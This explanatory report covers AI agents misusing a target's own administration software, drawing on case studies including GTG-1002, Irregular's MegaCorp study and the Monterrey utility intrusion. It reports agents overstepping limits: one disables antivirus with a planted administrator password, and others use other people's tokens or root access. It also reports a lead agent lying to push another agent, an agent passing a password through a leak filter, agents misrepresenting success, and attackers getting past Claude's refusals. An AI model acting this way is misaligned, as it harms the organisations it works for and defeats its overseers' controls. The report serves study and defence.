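# How autonomous AI agents use a target's own administration software in cyberattacks

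## Administration software, remote control and AI agents

Administration software is the programs and services that an organisation uses to configure, monitor and control its own computers, accounts and networks. It lets a few technicians install an update on thousands of laptops, close the account of someone who has left, or restart a server in another country. Anyone else who gains control of it can do the same things with the same authority. Criminal and state-backed intruders misused this software by hand for many years. Since 2025, some of them have passed much of the work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the results of the last.

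### From foothold to lasting control

An intrusion starts with a foothold, the first machine or account inside the target that the attacker controls. The attacker may get it by buying a stolen password, exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing server, or tricking an employee into running a malicious file. A foothold often gives little useful access on its own. A receptionist's laptop, for example, opens little beyond the receptionist's files. The attacker therefore explores the network, collects more passwords and keys, and uses them to reach other machines and accounts in the same organisation, which is called lateral movement. To keep access after a restart or a password change, the attacker also sets up command and control, a channel for sending instructions to the compromised machines and receiving results.

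Intruders often act within minutes of gaining access but remain undetected for much longer. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal groups in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their foothold to another system, and 27 seconds in the quickest case, as IT Supply Chain reported. Elastic, another security company, examined 27 cases of password-stealing malware and found that attackers logged in with the stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026). Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time that intruders remain undetected at 14 days, up from 11, and attributes the rise largely to long espionage operations and to North Koreans who take IT jobs under false names.

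Defenders describe these stages using terms from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit, first released in 2015. The catalogue is organised into 15 tactics, which are the purposes of steps in an attack, such as lateral movement or command and control. Each tactic includes techniques for achieving it. There are more than two hundred techniques in total, each with documented examples from real intrusions. Analysts working separately can label different incidents with the same identifier and compare them.

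*Remote Access Tools* (2018, last revised in May 2026), a typical MITRE entry, defines the technique as the use of legitimate remote access tools to set up an interactive command-and-control channel, and lists it under the command-and-control tactic. Its examples include the ransomware group Akira, which used the remote-desktop product AnyDesk to keep its access to victims, and the Russian group Sandworm, which used remote administration tools to open breakers on an electricity grid. The entry also lists countermeasures and describes a pattern for defenders to look for, in which a remote tool starts, is set to run again when the machine starts, holds a long connection to an outside server and launches a command prompt. All of these events also happen in ordinary support work, so a defender who sees them has to find out whether anyone in the IT department ordered them.

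MITRE lists software deployment tools, the central systems that install programs across an organisation, as a separate technique under lateral movement. It groups techniques by what the intruder gains, so the same product can appear under more than one technique.

### Why it suits an intruder

Living off the land means attacking with legitimate tools already on the target instead of bringing in malware. CISA (2024), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, wrote a guide to the practice with nine partner agencies in five countries, drawing on real intrusions and on exercises in which government staff attacked networks with permission. Intruders don't have to develop these tools, and using them leaves few of the usual warning signs, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file. Many organisations also haven't established what their administrators normally do, so a strange command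 does not stand out. Defenders rarely noticed the attacks in CISA's own exercises.

Administration software gives an intruder privileges as well as cover. CISA pointed out that products for remote management, patching and device management can run commands on every client machine, including domain controllers, the servers that check passwords for a whole Windows network. The products need these privileges to do their job. An intruder with only an operating system's built-in utilities must gain privileges one machine at a time, whereas one who controls a management server already has them on every machine it manages.

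The network traffic also looks normal, because the software generates the same traffic in everyday use. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) states that 82% of the company's detections involved no malware. That figure includes intruders who signed in with stolen accounts, so it measures the overall decline in malware use more than the misuse of administration software.

Better records would help, but organisations often lack them. CISA found that default logging settings capture too little detail to distinguish an intruder's commands from an administrator's, and that automated maintenance accounts perform so many privileged, odd-looking actions that analysts cannot keep up. In ITPro's *How to protect your business from living off the land attacks*, Razvan Ionescu of the security-testing company Pentest-Tools.com said that organisations have invested in detecting known malware,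 while their monitoring of management platforms and cloud consoles "remains thin". However, central software tends to keep central records, and an organisation that reads them can find in one place evidence it would otherwise have to piece together from hundreds of machines.

### The main classes

Remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, such as ScreenConnect, Atera and N-able N-central, lets support staff watch and operate many computers remotely. A small client program on each computer reports to a central server and carries out its commands, usually with more privileges than the computer's user has. Many small firms leave this work to an outside provider, so one server may control computers at dozens of companies. The server normally logs who connected to which computer and what they ran, and each computer records the client's installation and the programs the client started. Attackers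 can also break in through the server itself. In August 2026 they were exploiting two flaws that let them bypass N-central's login, one of which existed because N-able had not fully fixed the other, according to Blackpoint Cyber's *Blackpoint SOC Threat Pulse* (2026).

Device management systems such as Microsoft Intune enrol an organisation's laptops and phones, apply security settings, install applications, and lock or erase lost devices. On 11 March 2026, the medical technology company Stryker suffered a global network disruption after an intruder got into its Microsoft environment. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* says that Cisco Talos analysts thought the intruder had probably reached the Intune console, and that the intruder reportedly then used the console's remote wipe to reset company devices. A week later, CISA (2026)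 urged American organisations to harden such systems. The consoles log administrators' actions with the account, time and device. After a mass wipe, that log may be the best evidence left, because the wipe also erases the devices' own records.

A directory service lists an organisation's users, computers and groups, and controls who may sign in to what. In a Windows network this is usually Active Directory, where a domain administrator has authority over all computers and users. Anyone who copies the directory's database gets the whole organisation's stored passwords in scrambled form. Domain controllers can record sign-ins, new accounts and changes to powerful groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, that used Anthropic's language model Claude at every stage of its operations. The group stole VPN credentials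 belonging to a North African government technology authority and used them to take over the central account server. It took the credential database, more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

Configuration servers keep machines in a prescribed state and install software on them in bulk. Monitoring servers collect measurements from machines and raise an alarm when something fails. Both often hold credentials for these machines, and many can run a program on all of them at once. MITRE's *Software Deployment Tools* lists Threat Group-1314, which used a victim's own installation of the management platform Altiris to move through the network, and the ransomware group Medusa, which distributed its encryption program with BigFix and PDQ Deploy. The management server's job history normally shows what it distributed, when, and under whose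 account. On the receiving machine, an investigator sees only that the management client started a program, as it does during a routine update.

A control plane is the part of a cloud service or computing cluster that manages the rest. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), it creates servers, opens storage and grants permissions. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, it assigns programs to machines. It receives requests through a programming interface, often with a service credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies a program instead of a person. The credential's permissions limit what a request can do, but an intruder can sometimes expand them. Anthropic reported that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters started with one token stolen from a developer and had administrator rights over the victim's whole cloud environment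 about three hours later.

The large cloud providers all offer a log of control-plane requests (the AWS version is CloudTrail), and Kubernetes can keep an audit log. These logs can reveal a lot about an intrusion. Elastic Security Labs' *Threat Command* includes an investigation of an attacker's AI system that spent 16 days in four AWS accounts under eight identities, and at one point made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds, faster than any person could type. But each of the six detection rules that fired caught only part of the intrusion.

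Private network tools give a person or machine outside the office an address on the internal network. The most familiar is the virtual private network, or VPN; newer mesh networks connect machines directly to one another. These tools seldom send commands to other computers, but they provide access, since a server that refuses connections from the internet may accept one from inside the network. A VPN appliance typically records which account connected, from where, for how long and under which internal address, and an investigator can then trace that address through other machines' logs. Blackpoint Cyber counted nearly 30 incidents involving VPN appliances over 30 days in summer 2026 and cut off every one before the attacker delivered a payload.

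Code deployment systems store an organisation's source code, test each change and release it to the machines that run it. Programmers call the automated part a pipeline. A pipeline holds service credentials for the places where the software runs, and anything it releases arrives as the organisation's own code. CrowdStrike found attackers targeting pipelines and software registries in the first half of 2026, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026). The security company Acronis documented one such campaign, Red Heron, against Gitea, a server for storing code. The attackers adapted a public exploit that appeared the day after Gitea's developers released a fix, then copied repositories, collected credentials and moved to other systems, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).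 Code servers record each change and its author, and pipelines log each run, but the recorded author may be an attacker using someone else's account.

AI assistants with permission to run commands on staff computers now offer comparable reach.

### Software already in place and software an intruder installs

An intruder can take over administration software that the victim already runs or install a legitimate product that the victim doesn't use. Existing software already has machines enrolled and privileges granted, and the victim cannot simply ban it. A newly installed tool controls only the machines that the intruder has already reached, and the victim can detect it by checking installed software against an up-to-date list of approved products. Strictly speaking, only taking over existing software counts as living off the land, although CISA discusses the misuse of third-party remote tools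 alongside it.

Some intrusions combine the two. In attacks that Microsoft reported in February 2026, intruders exploited victims' internet-facing SolarWinds Web Help Desk servers, which handle support requests, then used legitimate RMM software to keep their access (Elastic Security Labs, *SolarWinds Web Help Desk Exploitation*, 2026).

In *Komari*, the security company Huntress reconstructs a simple case of an intruder installing administration software. Late on 16 April 2026, the intruder used an employee's stolen credentials to sign in to the VPN of a company that Huntress monitored, and from there reached a Windows workstation. The intruder tried to copy stored password data, but Microsoft's built-in antivirus quarantined the attempt. The intruder then opened a remote desktop session and installed Komari, a free monitoring tool popular with people who run their own servers, directly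 from the project's public download page, less than 22 minutes after the VPN login. Four minutes later, the intruder closed the desktop session because it was no longer needed.

The intruder had set up Komari, unmodified, as a command-and-control channel. Komari's client program keeps a connection open to a server that the user specifies, sends it measurements and accepts commands from it. On this workstation, the client ran with the highest local privileges and started when the machine did. Huntress isolated the workstation before the intruder issued any commands through the tool. It then isolated every other device on the network, because the company did not require a second login factor and other stolen accounts might still have worked. The firewall had logged the VPN session and the internal address it assigned, the same address appeared in the workstation's sign-in records, and Windows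 had logged the desktop session from start to finish. Huntress described a person typing at a prompt, with no sign of an AI agent, but the case shows that an intruder of any kind has to build very little.

In a late-2026 report, Elastic's researchers confirmed 23 cases in which attackers abused remote IT software, with ScreenConnect named most often, according to Help Net Security. DQ Channels gives the period as April to September 2026. Attackers got the software onto victims' machines through phishing pages and archives containing malicious scripts, among other methods. In one campaign, a fake digital invitation led to a hidden installation of ScreenConnect that connected to the attacker's server. In another case, the attacker failed to create user accounts on a compromised server and uploaded remote access software instead.

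The count of 23 does not show what share of intrusions take this form. Help Net Security's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026) reports that attackers used legitimate RMM software in 45% of the endpoint-related incidents (those involving a computer or phone rather than an online account) that Huntress recorded in the first quarter of 2026. In one of those incidents, a single click on a fake service agreement led to four different remote tools on the same device. Huntress's figure covers only the customers of one company and should not stand for all intrusions, but together with Elastic's cases it suggests that the practice is routine. Neither figure separates AI agents from human intruders.

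Administrators can also find it hard to tell their organisation's own remote tools from those an intruder has added. Help Net Security reported that Acronis examined more than 1.8 million computers running its RMM product and found at least one other remote management or access tool on 63.1% of them. Some of these tools are in daily use, and others may be left over from a previous IT provider. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar remote tool on a laptop could therefore easily assume it is legitimate, which helps intruders.

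### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer surrounds it with a program, often called scaffolding, that gives the model a goal and describes tools for running commands, opening web pages or querying databases. The model replies with the name of a tool and the input for it. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses that result to produce its next reply. The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or someone stops the program. On long tasks, the scaffolding also saves notes so that the work can resume later.

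An agent has the permissions of the account its tools run under, so if that is an administrator's account, the agent can do whatever the administrator can. If it finds a working service credential in a file, it can try that credential in its next step without any new programming. Administration software is easy for an agent to operate because the agent's language model reads and writes text. Much of this software has interfaces built for automation, which accept written commands and return written results.

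Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an early public case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state and labelled it GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology corporations, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had built software that connected Claude to ordinary open-source security-testing tools. They split the attack into small technical tasks and told the model the work was defensive testing.

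Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided whether to move from scouting to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and which data to take. In one worked example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes. The agent therefore accounted for 86 to 99% of the time in these examples. This is a little above Anthropic's overall estimate, as expected, because the examples leave out the choice of targets.

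Once inside a network, the agent listed internal services without human guidance and identified administrative interfaces, databases and platforms that schedule automated work. It also tried stolen credentials on internal APIs, stores of packaged software and logging systems. Anthropic described no takeover of a management console, so the case is better evidence that an agent can find administration software than that it can exploit it.

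Claude was also unreliable. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything. The security firm Irregular, which tests AI models for their developers, observed in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that this checking slowed the campaign. It also noted that each request, taken alone, looked like routine security work to both the AI provider and the target, and that only the sequence revealed the attack. Defenders face the same problem when attackers live off the land.

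*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, points out that the extent of the campaign's damage is unknown. Anthropic named no victims and could see only what passed through its own model.

For some time afterwards, few attackers worked this way. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used ATT&CK's categories to sort the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The holders of 560 accounts had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. Those 54 were rated as more dangerous, averaging 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale against 46.8 for the whole group. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it may well exclude careful operators.

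The exercise also exposed a gap in ATT&CK. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although its 30 techniques closely resembled those recorded for dozens of medium-risk actors. It differed from them in using an agent that chained the techniques together and chose what to do next, and ATT&CK had no identifier for that. MITRE has since begun to fill the gap. According to its *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version added techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

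By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that the operating model of the November 2025 campaign had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations it described. Those were the most notable operations the company had found, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI plays this role in cyberattacks generally. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but the approval steps in between are optional. Help Net Security reported that Acronis, in an investigation called BOSSAI, found a single operator who had connected more than ten AI models to attack tools and had set several of the tools to run without approval.

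### Three senses in which the use can be unplanned

The longer an agent works between human decisions, the more likely it is to end up using administration software that nobody had in mind. Describing this use as "unplanned" could mean three separate things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

One claim is that nobody did any targeted profiling, meaning research before an attack into which systems and software a particular victim runs. If so, the agent learned of the management server only by scanning the network or reading files on its foothold. Human criminals have long worked this way when they search the whole internet for any server with a known flaw. An agent makes the next steps easier because it can interpret an unfamiliar network quickly. The claim is hard to verify because the victim's logs seldom contain evidence of what the operator did before the attack.

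Another condition is that the agent was not told to look for that tool. For example, an operator might ask for the customer database, and the agent might choose the management server as the way to reach it. This condition is a matter of degree, because an order to list all internal services covers every console on the network without naming any. Proving it requires the operator's instructions to the agent, which the AI provider may have but the victim usually does not.

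The strongest claim is that nobody instructed the agent to attack. Suppose a company gives an agent a routine job, such as repairing a broken report, and the agent is denied access, finds an administrator's password and uses it. There is no criminal to look for, and the explanation has to come from the agent's training, its permissions or the wording of its task. To check this claim, an investigator needs the agent's complete instructions, including the standing ones that apply to every task. The claim does not cover an agent in a security exercise, which has orders to break into something, even if it then breaks into the wrong thing.

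These conditions can occur in any combination. For example, an office agent that nobody told to attack may have detailed information about its employer's network because it works there every day, while a criminal's agent may have no information about a victim but still have orders to look for RMM servers on any network it enters. In the November 2025 campaign, people chose the targets and ordered the intrusions, so the attack was planned. From Anthropic's account, targeting the administrative interfaces does not appear to have been planned, because the agent found them under a general order to discover internal services. Anthropic did not establish whether the operators had studied any of the thirty organisations beforehand.

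## A laboratory case: office agents that took administrator access

Attacks that are "unplanned" in the strongest sense, meaning that nobody told the agent to attack, are hard to study in real companies because outsiders seldom see an agent's full instructions. In a laboratory, researchers can record everything. Irregular's March 2026 report *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents that did routine office work in a simulated company, under instructions that never mentioned security or hacking. Some broke into internal systems, and one used an administrator's password to switch off a server's antivirus protection.

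### The simulated company

Irregular invented a firm called MegaCorp and built a real network for it, with working servers and applications. Agents there used the company wiki to answer questions, saved files to a backup server and drafted social media posts. Their tools could do much more than those jobs required. The agent that searched the wiki could run any code it wrote and reach the internet. The backup agent could run commands in PowerShell, the command language of Windows administrators, so MegaCorp did not need to build a separate download tool for every source. Those commands ran in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with few privileges.

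Irregular printed the agents' standing instructions in full. They describe each job and stress the need to finish it. The backup agent was told that downloads were urgent and that it should not accept errors "for any reason". The lead agent on the wiki job was told to be a strong manager, reject excuses from the agent under it and have that agent find creative ways around obstacles. According to Irregular, developers often write instructions this way because it gets more tasks done.

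The report gives much less detail about the rest of the design. Irregular identified the models only as public ones from leading AI developers. The Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* names those developers as Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, but doesn't link any of them to a particular result. Irregular did not publish the number of runs or a rate for any scenario. Its summary says that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs", which could mean one run in twenty or one in two. That is too vague to estimate how often an office agent would do this, or to compare one model with another. The full report gives some indication of frequency for the backup server attack. The agent was likely to refuse once the antivirus had blocked the file, and Irregular describes the completed attack as "one of the cases".

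### A blocked download on the backup server

In Irregular's scenario, an attacker who had got into the company's Slack, a workplace chat service, asked the backup agent to download a file from a link. The file was malware. The message was a polite request with the link, and it used no tricks or pressure.

The agent chose a download tool from its folder, and Windows Defender, Microsoft's built-in antivirus, blocked the file. In the run that Irregular reproduces, the agent noted that the server was critical and the download urgent, and tried to switch off Defender's live scanning. This failed because its account lacked the rights. The agent then opened another script in the same folder, which reported on the server's memory, processors and disks and contained an administrator's password in plain text. It used that password to switch off live scanning as administrator, then ran the download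 again, and the malware arrived on the server.

The agent used a valid account to change a legitimate setting and exploited no software flaw. CISA found that analysts struggle to distinguish this kind of event from routine maintenance. According to the report, the agent's new authority covered one server, and it sought nothing more once it had the file. But the attacker had used a single chat message to get malware onto an unprotected server, which would make a good foothold.

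As Irregular stresses, nobody told the agent to disable anything, but a person with bad intentions did start the attack, and the agent supplied the method. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports the same pattern across dozens of AI breaches, with people setting the objective and agents improvising the means.

### The wiki and the social media posts

The wiki scenario is a clearer example because it involved no attacker. A user asked when the chief executive would step down, and only a restricted report contained the answer. The analyst agent got an "access denied" message and told the lead agent. The lead agent then ordered the analyst to exploit vulnerabilities, falsely claiming that the board of directors was furious. The analyst found a secret key that programmers had left in the wiki software's source code and used it to pose as the wiki's administrator.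 It then retrieved the report, and the user got an answer.

In the remaining scenario, a malicious user demanded a post containing a password. The agents usually refused, but they sometimes got the password past a filter meant to stop leaks.

### Four proposed causes

Irregular named four factors that appeared to contribute, but said that not all of them have to be present in every case. Each could lead an agent to use administration software without any plan to attack, and later research by other groups is relevant to some of them.

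**Broad tool access.** An agent that can only fetch files can do nothing about a failed download except report it. An agent with a command line can also change the machine's settings, read unrelated files and start programs under another account. It is already using administration software, whatever its job. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programming agents went beyond harmless requests, for example by deleting a backup of passwords during a tidy-up. The study tested 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the framework around it. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which pauses to ask before it continues. A gap that large is hard to attribute to the model, since the model was the same, but permissions may not explain all of it because the frameworks also differ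 in other ways.

Prompts that urge persistence, like the backup agent's, rule out failure as an acceptable result, so the agent tries less ordinary options when the ordinary ones run out. If it lacks permission for something, an obvious next option is an administrator's account or a management console with that permission. The backup agent's written reasoning fits this explanation, since it repeated "urgent and important" from its instructions just before the agent used the password. Irregular doubted that developers could fix the problem by adding a line telling agents to be creative but not malicious.

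**Agents may treat obstacles as puzzles.** Most employees stop at an "access denied" message, but a security researcher may see it as a problem to solve. Irregular's explanation is that models often respond as the researcher would because they have learned from a great deal of security writing. Error messages can also contain information that helps an agent get past the obstacle. The backup agent's error message named Windows Defender, so the agent could tell which program was blocking it. The wiki's error page included a request to report vulnerabilities and a reference to a list of earlier ones.

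In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this persistence in a much larger experiment. They gave eight models software repairs that were solvable in a working environment, but first broke the environment, for instance by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could fix the fault, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Chen and colleagues write that agents treat such an impasse as "a puzzle to crack". Some agents guessed administrator passwords or tried to read protected credentials, and every unsafe request came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The share of runs with an unsafe request varied widely by model, up to 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

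*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a different result from a small experiment with programming agents, in which a gate enforced the limits and returned a plain refusal. In all 15 runs where agents met a blocked path, they stopped and reported it, although one had sent a request to a forbidden route.

**Pressure between agents.** The wiki analyst reported its failure and, on its own, might have stopped there. But the lead agent had orders not to accept a refusal, and it could not see the wiki. It answered each failure with a stronger demand, and no person was in the conversation to end it. An agent under this pressure can end up with administrator access even if it first responded by stopping. The backup agent worked alone, however, so an attack can happen without this pressure.

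### The planted password and the missing control

Irregular put the password where the agent would find it, in a script that was one of ten files in a folder the agent was instructed to use. The experiment therefore tests what an agent does with a password that is easy to find, and provides little evidence about whether an agent would find one in an ordinary company. An agent might even assume it was meant to use a password in that folder, though this one had just learned that its account could not change the setting.

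Irregular also claimed that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards, including giving each agent only the privileges it needed. Elsewhere in the report, Irregular calls leaving passwords in files a common bad practice, which is the better description. The stored password makes the scenario realistic, since real companies do leave passwords in scripts, but it weakens the claim that conventional security failed. Keeping the password out of that folder would have blocked the route this agent took.

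Whether an agent bypasses an obstacle seems to depend on the kind of obstacle. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real programming sessions partway through and had three recent models each continue every session, while another AI model played the user and the computer. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's credential lay in a nearby file, the agents used the credential in 1 to 6 of 100 runs, depending on the model. When a file was read-only, they got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100. Agents tended to describe the read-only file as a fault to repair, and a colleague's account is harder to see that way. The figure for credentials probably understates the risk, because in some runs the agent never came across the credential.

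The larger weakness in Irregular's study is that it reports no control condition. To show that urgent instructions cause attacks, a researcher would run the same task with the same model and tools, with and without the urgent wording, and compare the number of attacks. Irregular's scenarios combined broad tools, urgent instructions and an obstacle, so the published results can't separate their effects. The backup agent's references to urgency suggest that the wording played a part, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its actions.

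Other researchers have since run paired comparisons, although none tested Irregular's exact wording. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement and in none with it. Lim and Neo repeated their locked-file test with a written rule against editing or unlocking such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around the lock in any run, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100. Chen and colleagues gave the agent a tool for handing the problem to a person and told it to use the tool for faults it could not fix. The share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after it had enough evidence to stop fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

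These results support Irregular's general view that wording and permissions affect how far an agent goes, but they don't establish that an agent needs urgent wording to overstep. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 on computer tasks that it had made impossible, with some instructions encouraging workarounds and others discouraging them. The model often took unapproved workarounds even when the instructions discouraged them, which earlier Claude models had not done. Deleting the word "urgent" from such a model's instructions may do little to prevent it from overstepping.

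### Incidents outside the laboratory

Irregular cited two incidents from early 2026 as evidence that the behaviour already occurs in practice, but they are not equally strong evidence. Its source for the February incident is a Reddit post about OpenAI's Codex 5.3. According to the post, the programming agent tried to stop a web server, met a password prompt and found another way to get root privileges, which give full control of a machine. The account is plausible, but it relies on one user's word.

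Anthropic, the model's developer, reported the other incident in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. Staff were using early versions for their own work, and one asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, the code-hosting service, where it was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, the model searched an internal system, found an access token that it had identified as another person's, and used it. In a separate case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a Slack token on the computer it was running on and used it to post a question to a chatbot in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer.

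The GitHub incident closely resembles the backup scenario. In both, the agent met a login or permission barrier, found someone else's credential and used it to continue. The GitHub incident better fits the strongest sense of "unplanned" because the request was harmless. It did little damage, and the credential gave access to a code-hosting account, whereas the backup agent's gave access to a whole server. Anthropic also used an automated monitor to check about 10% of the model's actions in internal programming work. It found occasional other cases of aggressive token collection but did not report a rate.

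Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, told the press about a more damaging case from 2025. He said an agent at an unnamed California company attacked other parts of the network to take their computing power, and a business-critical system collapsed. No investigation has been published, so outsiders cannot check what the agent's instructions were or which accounts it used.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* comes closest to giving a rate from everyday work, though for related misconduct. It finds severe cases of evading oversight in around 2% of 8,600 real programming sessions, and of misrepresenting success in a similar share. Some of those agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, and an agent with that access can change the software an organisation runs without taking anyone's password.

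## The Monterrey water utility: a management gateway found without being asked for

In January 2026 an intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the offices to the utility's industrial equipment, identified it as a valuable target and tried to log in, but its attempts failed. Unlike Irregular's office agents, which had harmless jobs, this agent worked for an attacker who had planned the intrusion. But the attacker apparently hadn't planned to target that server, having asked only for a general survey of the network.

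### The campaign and its records

The utility was one victim of the Mexican campaign that MITRE later added to ATT&CK, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and mainly targeted government bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the campaign while searching the internet for traces of recent attacks. The attacker had left material in public view, including long conversations with Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. But the national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. The water utility did not immediately comment.

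Gambit asked Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, to examine the intrusion at the utility. Dragos reported its findings in *AI in the Breach*. Gambit lists nine government agencies as victims, while Dragos lists 11 government organisations plus the utility.

Outsiders have more evidence about this attack than about the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) points out that Anthropic published no technical traces of that campaign and that some independent researchers disputed its account. In the Mexican case, investigators recovered records from the attacker's own servers, covering 34 sessions in which a single operator gave 1,088 instructions and AI executed 5,317 commands in response. That is about five commands per instruction, so a person was steering the work closely, although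 an average for the whole campaign could hide long stretches without supervision.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the story. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, and Dragos concludes that utilities need industrial network monitoring, which it sells. Their judgements of the case's significance deserve more caution than the recovered instructions and scripts.

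Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and ran them. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote structured reports in Spanish, which the attacker used to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Gambit also said that the attacker asked ChatGPT for advice on lateral movement and on which credentials would open which systems. OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. Claude refused at first, and occasionally later, but the attacker got past its safeguards. Both companies banned the accounts.

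### What the gateway does

A water utility runs one network for office work such as email, billing and staff accounts, and another for operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Engineers try to keep the two networks apart, partly because many industrial controllers execute any command they receive. But office staff need readings from the plant, so some system has to carry data between them.

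The administration software in Monterrey was an industrial gateway called vNode, running on a server. Dragos describes it as a layer that passes data between operational technology and office systems and lets staff monitor and control industrial equipment through a web page on the internal network.

An intruder who controls such a gateway does not have to break through the boundary, because the gateway already has connections on both sides. In a later laboratory test, the consulting firm Booz Allen built a mock factory with real controllers and had AI models attack it, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). One model found a gateway that was already logged in to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. From there, it could have sent commands to the controllers while showing the operators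 false readings.

The gateway in Monterrey may have offered less, but the attacker never got far enough to find out. If the utility had set it up only to pass readings to the offices, an intruder would have gained information about the plant but no control over it.

### From a general survey to a login page

The attacker may have broken into the utility without AI. Gambit found that the attacker had broken into several of the campaign's victims by hand (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Once inside the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to gather intelligence across it.

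The vNode server turned up in the results, and Claude recognised its web page as a way into systems close to the industrial equipment. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* adds that Claude rated the server high-value because of its relevance to national infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. According to Dragos, Claude identified the server within hours of gaining access to the office network.

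The web page relied on a single password, which Claude assessed as a promising weakness. Claude read the vendor's documentation and other public material, then compiled lists of possible passwords, some of them the product's defaults and others specific to the utility. It tried them automatically in two rounds, and none worked. The attacker then moved on to stealing data from other systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or seen the plant's operations.

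The attempt failed, evidently because the password was on neither list. If the gateway had also required a second login factor, even a correct guess would not have been enough to get in. If only a few administrators' computers had been able to open the page, a survey from elsewhere in the offices might never have found it. Repeated failed logins on a page that few people use are also a clear warning, if someone reads the gateway's log. It is not publicly known whether anyone at the utility noticed them. In Check Point's review of AI-run attacks from that spring, every operation came to light through the attacker's carelessness or an AI provider's monitoring rather than the victim's own defences.

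### General knowledge in place of profiling

An intruder who wants to reach a utility's industrial systems would normally profile the utility first, for instance by reading its tenders and job advertisements to learn which products it uses. Without that research, someone used to office networks could easily overlook the gateway, because a scan shows it only as a login page with an unfamiliar name, among perhaps hundreds of others.

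A language model can often do without the research because it has learned from a large amount of public text, including product manuals, vendors' websites and engineers' discussions. It can identify the product from the wording of a login page, and it has learned from that text what the product is for, which here is connecting industrial equipment to office systems. A product with that purpose has to sit between the industrial and office networks, and at a water company the industrial equipment is likely to be pumps and valves. The model can make all of these inferences without knowing anything about this utility in advance, because each relies on facts about the product or the industry.

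This reconstructs how the recognition probably worked, but it fits what Dragos observed. Jay Deen, an analyst at the company, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI "rapidly interpreted an unfamiliar environment" and identified the OT infrastructure without prior context specific to industrial systems.

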